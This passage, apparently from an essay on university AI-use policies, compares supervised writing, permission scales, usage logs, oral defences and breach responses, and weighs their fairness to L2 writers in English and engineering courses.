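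Supervision makes the mark more trustworthy but does not teach students to write. The students without ChatGPT practised in monitored computer labs and improved least, although the lack of AI may not be the reason. Time limits are also a problem because L2 writers may need longer to find words and check sentences. In the English class, students could write a first draft under supervision, with a dictionary and plenty of time, and revise it at home. The engineering lecturer has no reason to supervise writing but might supervise a short calculation.

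#### A permission scale

A department can use the same set of labels for AI use on every assignment. *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) lists five levels: no AI, AI for planning, AI as a collaborator on the text, full use of AI, and exploration of new uses. Putting the level at the top of an assignment at least lets students know that there is a rule.

The order of the levels does not suit every course. Planning comes below help with the text, which makes some sense in an English class. In the engineering module, though, students are assessed partly on how they choose between designs, and not on their verbs. A lecturer who picked the planning level would allow help with the design choice but forbid harmless verb corrections. The collaboration level would allow the corrections, but would also let a model help draft the reasons for the design. The label is a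 useful start, but it needs a list of which help is allowed and which is not.

Evidence that the scale works is still limited. *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot, but three of the paper's four authors also wrote the updated scale. A fall in misconduct cases would not be enough to show that the scale works, because a rule that permits more AI use counts fewer uses as misconduct.

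#### Open use with a log or commentary

Teachers can also allow AI and ask students to record how they used it. Susanto and colleagues asked students to highlight any text that a model had written or substantially revised. Highlighting requires little English and lets the teacher see the record at a glance, but it relies on students being honest.

A commentary can reveal more about a student's decisions. *Embedding ChatGPT and process writing in academic writing* (Busteed and Gurney, 2026) describes a four-week writing course at a New Zealand university in early 2024. Students first rewrote a ChatGPT draft and found sources for its claims. They then wrote a second text on another topic without generative AI, and a third comparing the two experiences. To help students judge the drafts, the teachers used the acronym SPUD: shiny, pedestrian, unreliable and deformed.

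Busteed and Gurney analysed the reflections of 35 students, some of whom used English as an additional language. Many preferred to write from scratch. Several found the ChatGPT draft made more work because they had to search for sources for claims they had not chosen. One bilingual student found rewriting especially difficult. Others planned to use AI to get started or save time. The teachers thought working with the drafts could develop editing skills and critical thinking, but worried that students might come to depend on the software.

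The study did not measure whether anyone learned to write better. The reflections counted towards the students' marks, so students may have written what they thought their teachers wanted to hear, even though the marks depended on depth and clarity and not on opinions. In another study, *Product vs. Process* (2025), secondary school students put considerable effort into editing AI-generated text, but their final compositions improved little.

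The New Zealand course is still a useful model, because the teacher can read each student's AI-free text beside the one that began with ChatGPT. But a commentary gives L2 writers another piece of English to write, and they could have a model write that too. The English teacher could ask for notes on three changes and the reason for each. The engineering lecturer could accept the log in any language that someone in the department reads.

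Limiting how much AI students use may help them feel that the work is theirs. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 college students to write without AI, with up to three short replies from a model, or with unlimited access. The essays were of similar quality, but five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted theirs as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, the result is only a reason to try the idea on a larger scale. The study was also not specifically about L2 writers.

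#### An oral defence

None of these experiments tested oral defence. In engineering, students' spoken English matters less if they can answer on paper. The lecturer could ask which figures would change if the load on the footbridge doubled. Every student should get such a question, so that nobody has reason to take it as an accusation. In the English class, discussing word choice could help a student learn, but marking the discussion would turn a writing test partly into a speaking test.

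### Trying the rule on an L2 student

Çelik recommends testing every AI rule on a multilingual student, because rule-makers tend to imagine a native speaker. Çelik argues that AI policies now repeat three mistakes of plagiarism policies: treating a stage of learning as a moral failure, applying one standard of acceptable help to students with very different resources, and relying on software to identify the guilty.

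Çelik considers the rule "AI may be used for brainstorming but not for generating text" unfair to L2 writers, and this objection is right for this module. The rule has the same fault here as in the economics course. If an engineering student plans the footbridge report in Vietnamese, Claude could suggest the design but could not translate the student's own analysis.

The argument that restricting AI is unfair to L2 writers is much weaker in an English class. Producing sentences takes them longer, but they take the class to practise doing that, and when every student is an L2 writer, the rule cannot favour native speakers. Çelik also does not argue that L2 writers should use AI to generate essays.

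The hardest case is a writing course that mixes L1 and L2 students, like the one in New Zealand. A ban on AI slows L2 writers more than L1 writers, but L2 writers could also lose more practice if the ban were lifted. Extra time and feedback on drafts would reduce the burden on L2 writers while still leaving them to write their own sentences.

Çelik's comparison of generated essays to patchwriting is also only partly right. A lesson can help students who patchwrite or submit generated essays more than a penalty can. But patchwriters have usually done some work on the language already, while students who submit generated essays need to write something themselves before a teacher can discuss their writing with them.

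The comparison with text-matching software relies on tests from 2023. In one of them, no detector reached 80% accuracy. The best commercial detectors have since become much more accurate, but Çelik is still right that a detector's result should never be the only evidence. Policies are not repeating every mistake, though, since some universities have stopped using detectors.

Çelik also wants multilingual students on the committees that write the rules. A teacher can start smaller by showing the draft rule to two or three L2 students and asking which of their usual tools it allows. In a companion article on the New Zealand course, Gurney and Busteed (2026) explain that students could not use Grammarly for the AI-free text but could use their word processor's spelling and grammar checker. Students might not guess that difference, so a rule should name the tools.

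### Tutors and paid subscriptions

Whether a rule is fair also depends on what other help students can get. Wealthier students have long paid tutors to improve their essays, and a free chatbot offers similar help to classmates who cannot afford a tutor. If a course bans AI for work done at home, those classmates lose that help while wealthier students keep their tutors. This is a good argument for free grammar correction in the engineering module.

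However, access to good models is also unequal. Some students pay for a better model while others use a free one, and Busteed and Gurney point out that free tools may not stay free. If newer models raise weaker writers' scores, as Susanto and colleagues found, two students with the same level of English could get different marks because one has a better subscription.

A course that requires AI should give everyone the same tool, as Aldamen and colleagues did by creating the accounts themselves. This matters less for correcting grammar in an engineering course, where a free model can add a missing "s" to a verb and better prose earns no marks. Supervised writing prevents students from getting help from tutors or chatbots during the task, although a student with a tutor may still have had more practice beforehand.

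### What a first breach leads to

Students also need to know in advance what will happen if they break the rule. If an English student has Claude correct an essay, the teacher lacks evidence of the student's own grammar. The student could write a new essay under supervision and go over the mistakes with the teacher. After a first violation, the new essay could still earn full marks.

An engineering student who forgot to declare a translation could add the declaration and supply the original. If Claude chose the design, the student would have to redo that part and explain the new choice, because the lecturer has not yet seen the student do any engineering. Both responses are closer to the teaching Çelik asks for than to a misconduct charge. A student who invents calculation notes to hide a generated report has deceived the lecturer, and the rule can send that case to a misconduct panel even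 for a first offence.
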